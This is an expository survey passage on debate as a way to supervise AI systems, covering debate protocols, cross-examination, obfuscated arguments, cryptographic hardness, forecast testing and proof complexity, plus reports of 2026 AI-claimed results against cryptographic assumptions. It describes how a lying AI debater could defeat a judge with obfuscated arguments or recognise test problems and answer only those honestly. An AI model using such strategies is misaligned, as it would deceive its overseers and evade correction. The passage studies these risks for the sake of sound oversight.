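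Kol and Raz, in *Competing Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, returned to computations that a prover can feasibly carry out. Their provers disagree about the output of a circuit with *s* gates in *d* layers. The judge knows the circuit but not the input, and can look up one random point on a polynomial that encodes the input. This suits a client who reads a large data set once, keeps a single number and deletes the rest. If one prover is honest, the judge reaches the right answer with high probability after *r* rounds, in which the parties exchange about *d*^(1/*r*) bits times a power of log *s*. For a circuit with 10,000 layers, *d*^(1/*r*) is 10,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with four. An honest prover's running time is polynomial in *s*, so honesty remains feasible when the conversation is shortened.

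### When a step is a human judgment

In all these protocols the judge can carry out the disputed step itself. It can't do so when the step is a question such as whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed doubly-efficient debate for such cases. Their motivating example is a language model that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read every passage of every draft would be far too expensive.

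In their model, the procedure may be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle supplies human judgments and outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. The procedure takes *T* steps, any or all of which may be oracle queries of length *l*, so a person who checked the whole procedure unaided might have to make *T* judgments.

Single-prover methods fail here because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, IP = PSPACE is false for computations with access to a black box, or oracle. In sum-check, the judge has to evaluate a polynomial at points such as *x* = 5, which it can do because it has the formula. An oracle answers only questions that are strings of zeros and ones, and the judge cannot work out from a few answers what value a matching polynomial would take at 5.

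Bisection needs no polynomial, so it still works when an oracle is added. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a program runs in time *T* and memory *S*, the honest provers need time proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge needs time proportional to *S* log *T* and makes a constant number of queries. The logarithm in the honest provers' time comes from keeping track of the program's place in its memory. They put the judge's time in the best single-prover protocol at *S*² times a power of log *T*, and that protocol cannot handle an oracle. With a million bits of memory, *S*² is a million times *S*.

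The judge can avoid reading snapshots if the rules allow *cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. The judge and the provers may question copies of a prover that cannot communicate with each other, and the judge may read selected parts of the debate. Such copies are easy to make with a language model by deleting the earlier messages from its input. A lying copy cannot adjust its answer to match what another copy has said. For provers with unlimited computing power, Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

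In doubly-efficient debate, the protocol with cross-examination has three steps when the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question:

1. Alice writes out the full transcript of the procedure, including what she predicts a person would answer to each query.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step. If the step is a query, the judge asks a person.

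In a procedure of a million steps, twenty bits are enough to identify the disputed step, and a person makes at most one judgment. The honest provers' time is still proportional to *T* log *T*, and the judge's time to *l* log *T*.

An honest Bob runs the procedure himself and looks for the first entry where Alice's transcript differs from his. If her final answer is false, there must be such an entry. Everything before it is correct, so it does not follow from the entries it depends on, and the judge will see this. The transcript has *T* entries, so the time Bob needs to read it does not depend on how long Alice spent searching for the most misleading one. In the abstract of the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, the liar may take exponentially many steps, while the formal definition sets no limit.

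The theorem's guarantee meets the absolute standard of efficiency but not the relative one, because honesty can still take more work than lying. A lying Bob can dispute a random step with no work, while an honest Alice has to write out the whole transcript. Bob will lose, but Alice has to do the full computation each time.

### When judgments vary

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for a *stochastic* oracle, which answers each query "yes" with some fixed probability. In their example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn gives a model a plan for reviewing the literature. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws.

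Alice goes through the procedure step by step. At each query she states the probability that a person would say "yes", for example three quarters for the statement that a study is flawed. To draw an answer with that probability, Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and record "yes" if the result is at most Alice's probability. The draw is fair if at least one of the numbers is truly random. Bob may stop the debate at any step, in which case the judge puts that step's question to human raters many times, and Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to her figure. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

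Large misstatements are easy to catch, but Alice could shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Over a million steps, such shading might reverse the conclusion. To prevent this, the theorem requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ on every question changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most *K*δ. The protocol makes the judge's test strict enough that undetected shading shifts this probability by at most 1/150.

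*K* can vary widely. One procedure asks a million questions and concludes "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If each answer is certain to be "yes", so is the conclusion. Lowering the probability of each "yes" by one in a million lowers the probability of a "yes" conclusion to about 37 per cent, so *K* is more than 600,000. Another procedure follows the majority of a million answers, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of being "yes". Lowering each probability by several percentage points barely changes the probability that it concludes "yes", and *K* is about 2.5.

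Under this condition, an honest prover of a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a false claim succeeds with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate about 140 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to below 1 per cent. The next table lists the resources a single run requires, omitting constant factors.

| Protocol | Condition | Honest provers' time | Judge's time | Judge's queries |
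|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | fixed answers, memory *S* | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination | fixed answers | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination | varying answers, *K*-Lipschitz | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The judge saves human effort in the last case only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. Otherwise *K*² is as large as *T*, and people might as well check every step. The procedure that needs a million "yes" answers is far beyond this limit, so the theorem doesn't reduce human effort for a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold and is a matter of opinion. If *K* stays constant as procedures get longer, so does the number of human judgments.

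That constant can be very large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to one disputed question. Constants in such proofs are seldom the best possible, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different ones in a computer-checked version of the proof. But the judge must detect a discrepancy of 1/600, and for probabilities near one half, any method would need on the order of a hundred thousand answers. The honest debater has even more work to do. For a procedure of a million steps, the formula requires it to draw about 80 million predicted answers at every step, which counts as polynomial time but is impractical.

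### The price is a written argument

In the time bounds, *T* is the length of an argument that a person could check step by step, not the time a model needed to reach its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theorems. The debaters must be able to write out the whole argument, even though the judge will look at only one step.

A model may have no argument that a person could check. For example, it may have learned a reliable rule of thumb from so many examples that a checkable argument would have to go through much of the training data. A checkable argument may also exist but be too long. If a model reaches its answer in 10,000 steps and the length of the checkable argument is the cube of that number, the argument has a trillion steps. The theorem still applies, because a cube is a polynomial, but the honest side may be unable to finish. Debaters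 could try to write out only the disputed part in full detail, but a liar can then use obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some protocol gives the honest side an efficient strategy when no checkable transcript of polynomial length exists.

The theorems extend to problems where someone has to find a solution before anyone can check it. Alice first presents the solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each part, and the debate is then about the procedure for checking it. The time bounds stay essentially the same, but they assume that an honest Alice already has the solution, as a prover may already have a colouring of a graph, and they don't include the work of finding it.

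Honest debaters must also predict human judgment very accurately. Suppose Alice argues for a true claim in a million steps, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of mispredicting the human answer at each step. She has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake, and in the version with fixed answers a well-informed Bob can point to it and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask, but do not resolve, whether approximately correct predictions could be enough and whether debate still works when the human judgments are wrong on some questions.

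They propose using these protocols in training, where the debaters play against copies of themselves and human raters answer the judge's queries. Once the model is in use, users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The debate then needs no human input, but the debaters still have to write out and check an argument for every question.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study only the judge's work. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate combined, that a judge must read to always reach the right answer. The debate can be any length.

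The upper bound comes from cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with *s* gates answers the question. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2^*q* different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, each of them must be among those positions, so *q* must be at least log₂ *n*. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only 3 bits.

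For PSPACE problems, *s* is the size of the judge's calculation in an ordinary debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an added polynomial-length hint that may depend only on the input's length.

They illustrate the result with an input of a million bits, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is the lower bound for an input of that size. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's calculation. It is 43 bits if the calculation takes *n*² gates, which is still tiny compared with the input. Proving that some problem in P needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits would be a breakthrough elsewhere in complexity theory, because it would show that the problem requires circuits with at least 8*n* gates.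 The best such bound known for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

These results do not limit how much work the honest debater must do. In a game with alternating quantifiers and a thousand variables, the judge reads 33 bits if its final calculation has a billion gates, but the honest debater still has to find winning moves among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible endings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

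The judge can read less while the honest side writes more. Consider a circuit with a million gates in a thousand layers. The debaters can settle its output by starting at the top and moving down one layer at a time, taking turns to name the input that supports their own claim. They write one bit per layer, so the judge reads about a thousand bits. With cross-examination the judge reads only 23 bits, but Alice must write a million gate values. In both versions an honest debater must first evaluate the circuit.

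## Hardness from cryptography and whom it burdens

In cross-examination, an honest Bob catches a lying Alice because he has worked out every entry of the transcript himself. When the full argument is too long to write, the debaters have to argue from an outline, where each entry stands for reasoning that nobody has written out. Bob may then know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which entry is wrong, and he loses if that entry is computationally hard to find.

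Cryptographers know many problems like this, where it is easy to show that something exists but hard to find it. They use such problems to protect honest people, who hold a secret that makes the problem easy. In a debate about public facts, nobody holds such a secret, and the honest side can be the one that has to solve the hard problem.

### A lie whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described this problem, called *obfuscated arguments*, in 2020. An obfuscated argument derives a false conclusion from many subclaims, at least one of which is false. Both debaters know that the argument is flawed, but neither can feasibly find the flaw, and any single subclaim is very likely to be true.

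Their illustration uses prime numbers, and it also works with small ones. Suppose Bob, who is honest, says that 8051 is not prime. By a theorem of Fermat, if an odd number *N* is prime, then 2 to the power *N* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *N*. With twelve squarings and eight doublings, Bob finds that 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves a remainder of 2274 on division by 8051, so 8051 is not prime. His calculation doesn't reveal any factor.

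Alice argues that 8051 is prime. If it were not, she says, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. She then divides the possible factors into four intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of 8051.

| Alice's subclaim | Status |
|---|---|
| No number from 2 to 23 divides 8051 | true |
| No number from 24 to 45 divides 8051 | true |
| No number from 46 to 67 divides 8051 | true |
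| No number from 68 to 89 divides 8051 | false, because 83 × 97 = 8051 |

Bob knows from his calculation that one of the four subclaims is false, but not which one. If he disputes any of the first three, the debate moves to a true statement and Alice wins. He has to know something about the factor 83 to choose the fourth reliably. The number here is small enough that he can find 83 by trying the primes in order, which takes 23 divisions.

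RSA-2048 is a 617-digit challenge number whose maker multiplied two secret primes of about 309 digits each. Fermat's test can show that it is composite with about two thousand squarings, which a laptop does in a moment. Finding a factor by trying the primes in order would take more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Much faster factoring methods exist, but no published one is feasible for a number this large.

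Alice divides the possible factors into a thousand intervals and says that each is empty. This takes her almost no computation, and she doesn't need to know the factors. If Bob picks an interval at random, he has one chance in a thousand of disputing the false subclaim. If he does, Alice divides that interval into a thousand smaller ones, and he has to choose correctly again. If Bob always chose correctly, he would reach the factor after about 103 rounds, so his strategy would be a factoring algorithm. The theorems about debate imply that a winning honest strategy exists, but nobody knows how to carry it out.

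Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate. The judge could run Fermat's test, or Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to name a factor proves nothing. They worried more about less obvious cases, which they had seen when people debated physics problems.

They also gave a general strategy for lying. Alice splits a false claim into subclaims so that Bob cannot tell which is false, and Bob disputes one. If that subclaim is true, she can defend it honestly. If it is false, she splits it again, and from then on she may assume whatever Bob left undisputed. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to derive whatever she likes.

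### Two rules that fail

A judge could require Bob to point to the flaw or lose. Under this rule, Alice wins with her thousand intervals.

Under the opposite rule, Bob could win by declaring that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which a liar can say about any argument. Suppose the honest side proves that RSA-2048 is not prime by giving the result of a test and a long proof that the test is reliable. The liar replies that some step in the proof is wrong but that it is hard to say which. If the judge accepts that reply, the honest side loses whenever it defends a true claim with a long argument.

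The judge cannot easily tell the two situations apart, because in both, one debater presents a complicated argument and the other says it contains an error but cannot find it. Random checks don't help much, since they usually miss a single wrong step in a long argument.

An honest expert may suspect that the liar's argument is needlessly roundabout. This suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may be unable to turn it into steps that a judge can check. The judge cannot use length to identify the liar's argument, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. The judge also cannot require an argument to follow the debater's own reasoning, because an honest debater who reached the answer by intuition has to construct a different argument for the judge.

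Giving Bob more computing time sometimes helps. If Alice claims that a design is the best possible, a Bob with twice her computing time may find a better one, and the judge can see whether the verdict depends on which side has more time. This works when extra effort brings gradual improvement, but in factoring, a search may make no progress until it finds a factor.

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out their complete arguments, as in doubly-efficient debate, if the arguments are short enough. In Barnes and Christiano's complexity analogy, debaters limited to polynomial time can then settle only problems in MA, where one polynomial-length message convinces a judge who may toss coins. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. Longer arguments could be trusted only if a false conclusion required so many errors that a random check would find one.

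The problem also arises in iterated amplification, which, like debate, is a proposed way to supervise AI systems. A model answers a question by splitting it into subquestions for copies of itself. If it chooses subquestions that the copies cannot answer reliably, it may reach a wrong conclusion without any step looking suspicious.

### Testing the liar on related problems

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and Irving extended the model of doubly-efficient debate to describe the difficulty precisely. They added a second oracle to represent the heuristics of a trained AI system. This oracle answers some questions that people cannot judge directly and returns "I don't know" for others. A longer argument whose steps people can judge can also settle each question put to the oracle.

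Suppose an argument consults this oracle a thousand times, and each answer would take a thousand human-checkable steps to justify. The complete argument has a million steps, but a recursive debate seems to avoid most of them. Alice writes down the thousand answers, Bob disputes one, and Alice justifies only that one, so the debate has about two thousand entries. With four such levels, the debate would have about four thousand entries, while the complete argument would have 10¹² steps.

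These savings disappear if the oracle returns "I don't know" to all thousand questions. Alice can still fill in a thousand guesses, only one of them wrong, and Bob may have to work through the justification of every answer to find it, which takes up to a million steps.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems of the kind she claims to have solved. In the factoring debate, Bob picks two large primes and multiplies them. He then asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate to say which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy claims, as Alice did, that every interval is empty, Bob reveals his primes and wins. He does not have to factor anything, because he chose the primes himself.

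This works only if Bob can create problems with known solutions that Alice can't distinguish from the original problem. If Bob's numbers came from a slightly different distribution, Alice might recognise them as tests and answer those honestly. She could also reply "I don't know" whenever Bob tests her. The judge would then need a reason to treat that reply as evidence about the original problem, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had no formal account of when two problems are similar enough to justify doing so.

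For some problems, Bob can't prepare a solution in advance. For example, if *h* is a cryptographic hash function, the task might be to find, for a given text *x*, a text *w* such that *h*(*x*, *w*) begins with a long run of zeros. Bob knows no quicker way to create a solved example than to search for one. If the target may be any value *y*, however, he can easily plant a solution. He chooses *x* and *w*, computes *y* = *h*(*x*, *w*), and asks Alice to find a *w* for that *x* and *y*. He can similarly plant a clique in a graph by choosing the dots first and then drawing the lines between them.

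Brown-Cohen and Irving considered a general condition that would guarantee a supply of solved examples, but it is too demanding for an honest debater because it involves the negated version of each problem, which can be far harder than the original. For example, finding a route of at most a given length between two points is easy, but finding one longer than a given length that never visits a point twice is NP-hard. A debater who can solve the first problem honestly could still fail a test based on the second.

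This is a research proposal. It seems to work for one family of examples but not for some others, and no theorem identifies the problems it can handle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later developed protocols in which nobody has to find the flaw.

### Secrets that help the honest side

Bob's prepared solution is a *trapdoor*, a piece of information that makes a hard problem easy for whoever has it. Public-key cryptography depends on trapdoors, and it uses the same factoring problem to burden an attacker.

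A signer uses a digital signature to defend the claim that a message came from her. Suppose Alice, now honest, publishes the number 8051 and the exponent 5. She knows that 8051 is 83 × 97, so she can compute a secret exponent, 3149. Raising to this power undoes raising to the fifth power because 5 × 3149 is one more than a multiple of 82 × 96. To sign the message 3388, she raises 3388 to the power 3149, divides by 8051 and sends the remainder, which is 10. The judge computes 10⁵ = 100,000, divides by 8051 and gets the original message, 3388, as the remainder.

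A forger who doesn't know the factors of 8051 has to find a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 3388 when divided by 8051. Trying every number is easy here, but hopeless when the divisor has 617 digits. An honest signer using a divisor of that size needs a few thousand multiplications.

Practical systems hash the message before signing it. Without this step, a forger could choose the signature 10 first, compute its fifth power, and present the result, 3388, as a message that Alice had signed. This works backwards from the answer, much like Bob's method for making solved examples. With hashing, the forger would also have to find a text whose hash is 3388, which is hard.

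Anyone who can factor the published number can forge signatures. Nobody has proved that forging them requires factoring, or that factoring is hard. Rompel proved in 1990 that signatures can be built from any *one-way function*, one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so they need not rely on factoring. If P equalled NP, no such function would exist, because anyone could search efficiently for an input that gives the desired output. An unconditional proof that signatures are secure would therefore prove that P differs from NP.

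A trapdoor only helps with claims that involve the secret. Alice can use one to show that she wrote a message, but if she learned from public evidence that a drug works, she has no secret that makes this easier for her to show than for a liar to deny. Computationally sound proofs come closer to what she needs, because a liar has to solve a hard problem to cheat, while the honest prover doesn't need a secret.

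### A smaller advantage, without a trapdoor

Merkle devised a way for two honest people, Alice and Bob, to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. The method relies only on puzzles that take a known amount of work to solve.

Alice writes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and hides a random serial number and a random key. She sends them all to Bob in scrambled order. Bob picks one, solves it, and announces the serial number he found. Alice looks up the matching key, which they now share. An eavesdropper hears the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so on average she must solve half a million puzzles to find the key.

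Alice and Bob each take about a million steps, while the eavesdropper takes about 5 × 10¹¹. In general, if each of them takes *n* steps, she needs around *n*², so increasing their work tenfold increases hers a hundredfold. This imbalance is the reverse of the one in the two-level debate, where the liar wrote a thousand answers and the honest side had to work through a million steps.

A quadratic advantage may be too small if the eavesdropper has much more computing power. In this example, half a million computers would let her finish as quickly as Bob. Cryptographers wondered whether cleverer puzzles could give a larger advantage. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved in 1989 that if Alice and Bob rely only on a random function and query it *n* times, an eavesdropper needs at most about *n*⁶ queries to find their key. Barak and Mahmoody reduced this to a constant times *n*² in 2009, which showed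 that Merkle's quadratic advantage is the best possible in this setting.

Their theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it counts only queries to the random function and allows the attacker unlimited computation in between. It also does not cover schemes that use the algebraic structure of a problem, such as factoring or discrete logarithms. Those schemes may give the honest side a much larger advantage, but whether they do depends on unproved assumptions.

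### Pretending to know the odds

A liar can also claim to know something they don't. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of rain each morning and claims to know the true odds. After a fixed number of days, a judge looks at the forecasts and the weather and passes or fails the forecaster. A reasonable test should have, say, at least a 99 per cent chance of passing anyone who knows the true odds.

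Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any such test with the same 99 per cent probability, whatever the weather does. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, who chooses the weather. A forecaster who knew the odds Nature was using could pass 99 per cent of the time by announcing them. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves in this game doesn't matter, so some randomised way of forecasting must also pass 99 per cent of the time against every possible sequence of weather.

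No test of this kind lets the judge tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. But the minimax theorem shows only that the ignorant forecaster's strategy exists. A hundred days of weather can turn out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and computing a strategy that does well against all of them may take far too long.

Fortnow and Vohra used this gap in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009). They constructed a test that the judge can run in linear time. An ignorant forecaster must solve a computationally hard problem to pass it regardless of the weather.

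Such a test can use factoring. The judge records a rainy day as 1 and a dry day as 0. Suppose the first thirteen days read 1111101110011, which is 8051 in binary, and the next seven read 1010011, which is 83, one of its factors. The judge multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to what happened on each of those seven days, and fails the forecaster if the product is below 1 per cent. Someone who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every day gets 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent, and fails.

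A forecaster who knows the true odds has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing the test. Only one sequence of seven days encodes the smaller factor of 8051. If the true probability of that sequence is below 1 per cent, the forecaster will rarely face it. If the probability is higher, the product of the true forecasts is high enough to pass. This part of the argument needs no assumption.

To pass this test, an ignorant forecaster has to give the digits of the factor a reasonable probability before seeing them. For a number of 617 digits, the first 2,048 days would spell the number in binary and the next 1,024 its smaller factor. A forecaster who could reliably pass on every such sequence could be used to factor the number. One would feed in the number as weather, then draw each later day's weather at random using the forecaster's own probabilities. Each attempt would have about a 1 per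 cent chance of spelling out the factor, so a few hundred would probably be enough. If factoring is infeasible, then no feasible strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass the test every time.

The construction rules out an efficient method of bluffing that works against every test. The test itself is not much use for judging real forecasters, because real weather does not spell out numbers and their factors, and without them the judge has no reason to fail anyone. As with computationally sound proofs, the judge's protection depends on assuming that liars have limited computing power. The honest forecaster has little extra work to do because the model assumes they already know the odds. A forecaster who had to calculate the odds from public information might face the same factoring problem as the liar.

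### Where the assumptions stand

Few of these hardness assumptions are likely to be proved soon. People trust them mostly because many have tried and failed to find fast algorithms. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced results that cast doubt on some of these assumptions.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi put forward in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that it says refutes this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm counts the solutions of 3-SAT formulas exactly, in subexponential time and with polynomial memory. Tamindir's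 *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours and said that its own model had found the central algorithm without human input.

Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this bound would still refute the hypothesis. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. Tamindir reports that Stefan Szeider of TU Wien described this as work left for reviewers, although he expected the proof to survive.

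Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent review of OpenAI's proof. They have said their participation should not count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described both results as claims.

If the refutations hold, many published lower bounds that assume the hypothesis will lose their support. The boundary between feasible and infeasible honest strategies would not move, because theorists draw it at polynomial time and a subexponential algorithm can be far slower. For example, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power *n*/log *n* steps is subexponential, but it still needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a thousand variables. Neither result settles whether P equals NP. Factoring already had subexponential algorithms,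 so the RSA-2048 example never depended on the hypothesis.

The consequences for elliptic-curve cryptography are less clear. Its users rely on the difficulty of finding *m*, given a point on a curve and the result of adding that point to itself *m* times. The best general attack on P-256, a curve widely used on the internet, takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. The preprint describing the faster attack that Guan and colleagues cite appeared on 28 October. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* gives the attack's expected running time as 2 to the power O(*b*/(log *b*)^(1/4)), where *b* is the number of bits in the field size, and says that the work builds on the claimed refutations.

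It is hard to tell from this formula how long an attack on P-256 would take, because the formula leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified. With *b* = 256 and logarithms to base 2, the running time would be about 2¹⁵² if the constant were 1, which is slower than the existing attack, and about 2⁷⁶ if it were one half, which would be alarming. The preprint gives no concrete estimate of the computation needed for P-256 and has not passed peer review, Root.cz reports, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way. A team at Zhejiang University has claimed a version that uses no randomness, but it depends on a construction by OpenAI that nobody has yet described in public.

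On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems now in use, but it has not disclosed what they are. A joint statement with two other US agencies said recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports.

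Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. His main evidence is the list of algorithms that the NSA tells operators to look for. The list includes every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, and it omits factoring-based RSA. Google has since announced that, from March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for websites whose certificates depend on an authority that signs with P-256. Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google did not explain why it singled out that curve.

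Valsorda's reading is plausible, but it is based on hints. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) agrees with it and adds that no public paper explains what is wrong with the curve. We therefore don't know whether the undisclosed discovery is related to the October preprint.

Lattice problems, which underlie the main post-quantum standards, have held up better. On 30 November, Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind two of those standards. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that cryptographers who assessed the attack called it very far from practical. One of them, Christopher Peikert, said the result made lattice designs without special algebraic structure look more secure by comparison. Mahadev's protocol for checking quantum computers relies on the hardness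 of learning with errors, a problem without that structure.

The public evidence on factoring is mixed. Valsorda notes that the agency still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit numbers as a temporary measure. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, records that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, says he has been briefed and advises people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected. int08h relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, including factoring. If companies avoid such research or keep its results private, the absence of a published attack becomes weaker evidence that a problem is hard.

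A fast factoring algorithm would harm the honest side in some of these protocols and help it in others. Forgers could sign messages in other people's names, and an ignorant forecaster could pass the test built on factoring. But Bob could find the factor of RSA-2048, point to the right interval, and win his debate with Alice. Merkle's puzzles would keep their quadratic advantage as long as the function used to build them still behaved like a random one.

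## Short proofs that are hard to find

A debater with a true claim can lose because no argument for it is short enough to present, or because a short argument exists but the debater cannot find it. Researchers in *proof complexity*, the branch of complexity theory that studies written proofs, treat these as separate problems. They fix the rules of argument, then ask how long the shortest proof of a true statement is and how much computation it takes to find a proof of roughly that length.

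### Proof systems and resolution

*The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) defines a *proof system* as a polynomial-time function that turns every string into a true statement and reaches every true statement. A string is a proof of the statement the function returns for it. Gibberish returns some fixed truth, such as "p or not p", so it never proves anything false. Under this definition, every true statement has a proof, which a judge can check in time polynomial in the proof's length. The definition does not limit that length or provide a way to find a proof.

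The statements here are *tautologies*, formulas made of "and", "or" and "not" that are true whatever values their variables take. Cook and Reckhow showed that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exists exactly when NP equals coNP. They conjectured that no conventional proof system has this property.

Theorists have studied *resolution* more than any other proof system. Atserias and Müller (2019) note in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that most modern programs for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable build on it. Resolution works on a list of conditions called *clauses*, each joining variables or negated variables with "or". A resolution proof shows that no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, so theorists call it a *refutation*.

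The only rule combines a clause "C or v" with a clause "D or not v" to give "C or D". The rule is sound because v is either false, so that C must hold, or true, so that D must hold. A refutation ends when it combines "v" with "not v", which leaves an empty clause that nothing can satisfy. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, give an example with five clauses:

| Line | Clause | Reason |
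|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not y or z | given |
| 3 | not x or z | given |
| 4 | not z or w | given |
| 5 | not z or not w | given |
| 6 | not z | from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | not x | from 3 and 6 |
| 8 | x or not y | from 2 and 6 |
| 9 | x | from 1 and 8 |
| 10 | (empty) | from 7 and 9 |

Line 6 holds because if z were true, w would have to be both true and false. The refutation takes five steps, while a judge who tried every assignment would have to check sixteen assignments. An unsatisfiable list with *n* variables always has a refutation of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 lines, which amounts to trying every assignment. With fifty variables, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ lines.

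### Pigeons and holes

Some lists have no refutation that is much shorter. The *pigeonhole principle* is the fact that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. The opposite claim can be written as a list of clauses, with one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. The variable is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and the rest forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. With 100 holes, there are 10,100 variables and 505,101 clauses.

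In *The intractability of resolution*, Haken (1985) proved that the shortest refutations of these formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula. Nordström and de Rezende state his bound as exponential in *n*, but the formula's length grows like *n*³, so the bound is exponential only in the cube root of the length. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, describe Haken's bound as superpolynomial and credit exponential bounds to later authors. For some other formulas, theorists have proved bounds exponential in the full length, so their shortest refutations are about as long as any formula of that length could require.

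Better search cannot help here, because resolution has no short proof of these formulas. The obstacle is the proof format, since the claim itself is obvious by counting. Haken points out that *extended resolution*, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, has polynomial-length proofs of the same formulas. A debater allowed to use abbreviations could therefore write out the argument for 100 holes, which would be impossible for one confined to resolution.

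Long refutations are also a problem in practice, when a client delegates the search to a server and has to check the answer. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) proposes that the server convince the client through an interactive proof instead of a written certificate. The aim is to reduce the client's work, though this may add to the server's.

### Questioning a liar

*How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted and Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák and Buss, 1995) describes proofs as a game between two players. One player, the liar, claims to hold an assignment that makes a tautology false. The other, the prover, asks whether various formulas are true or false under that assignment. The liar answers each question, and the prover wins once the answers contradict each other.

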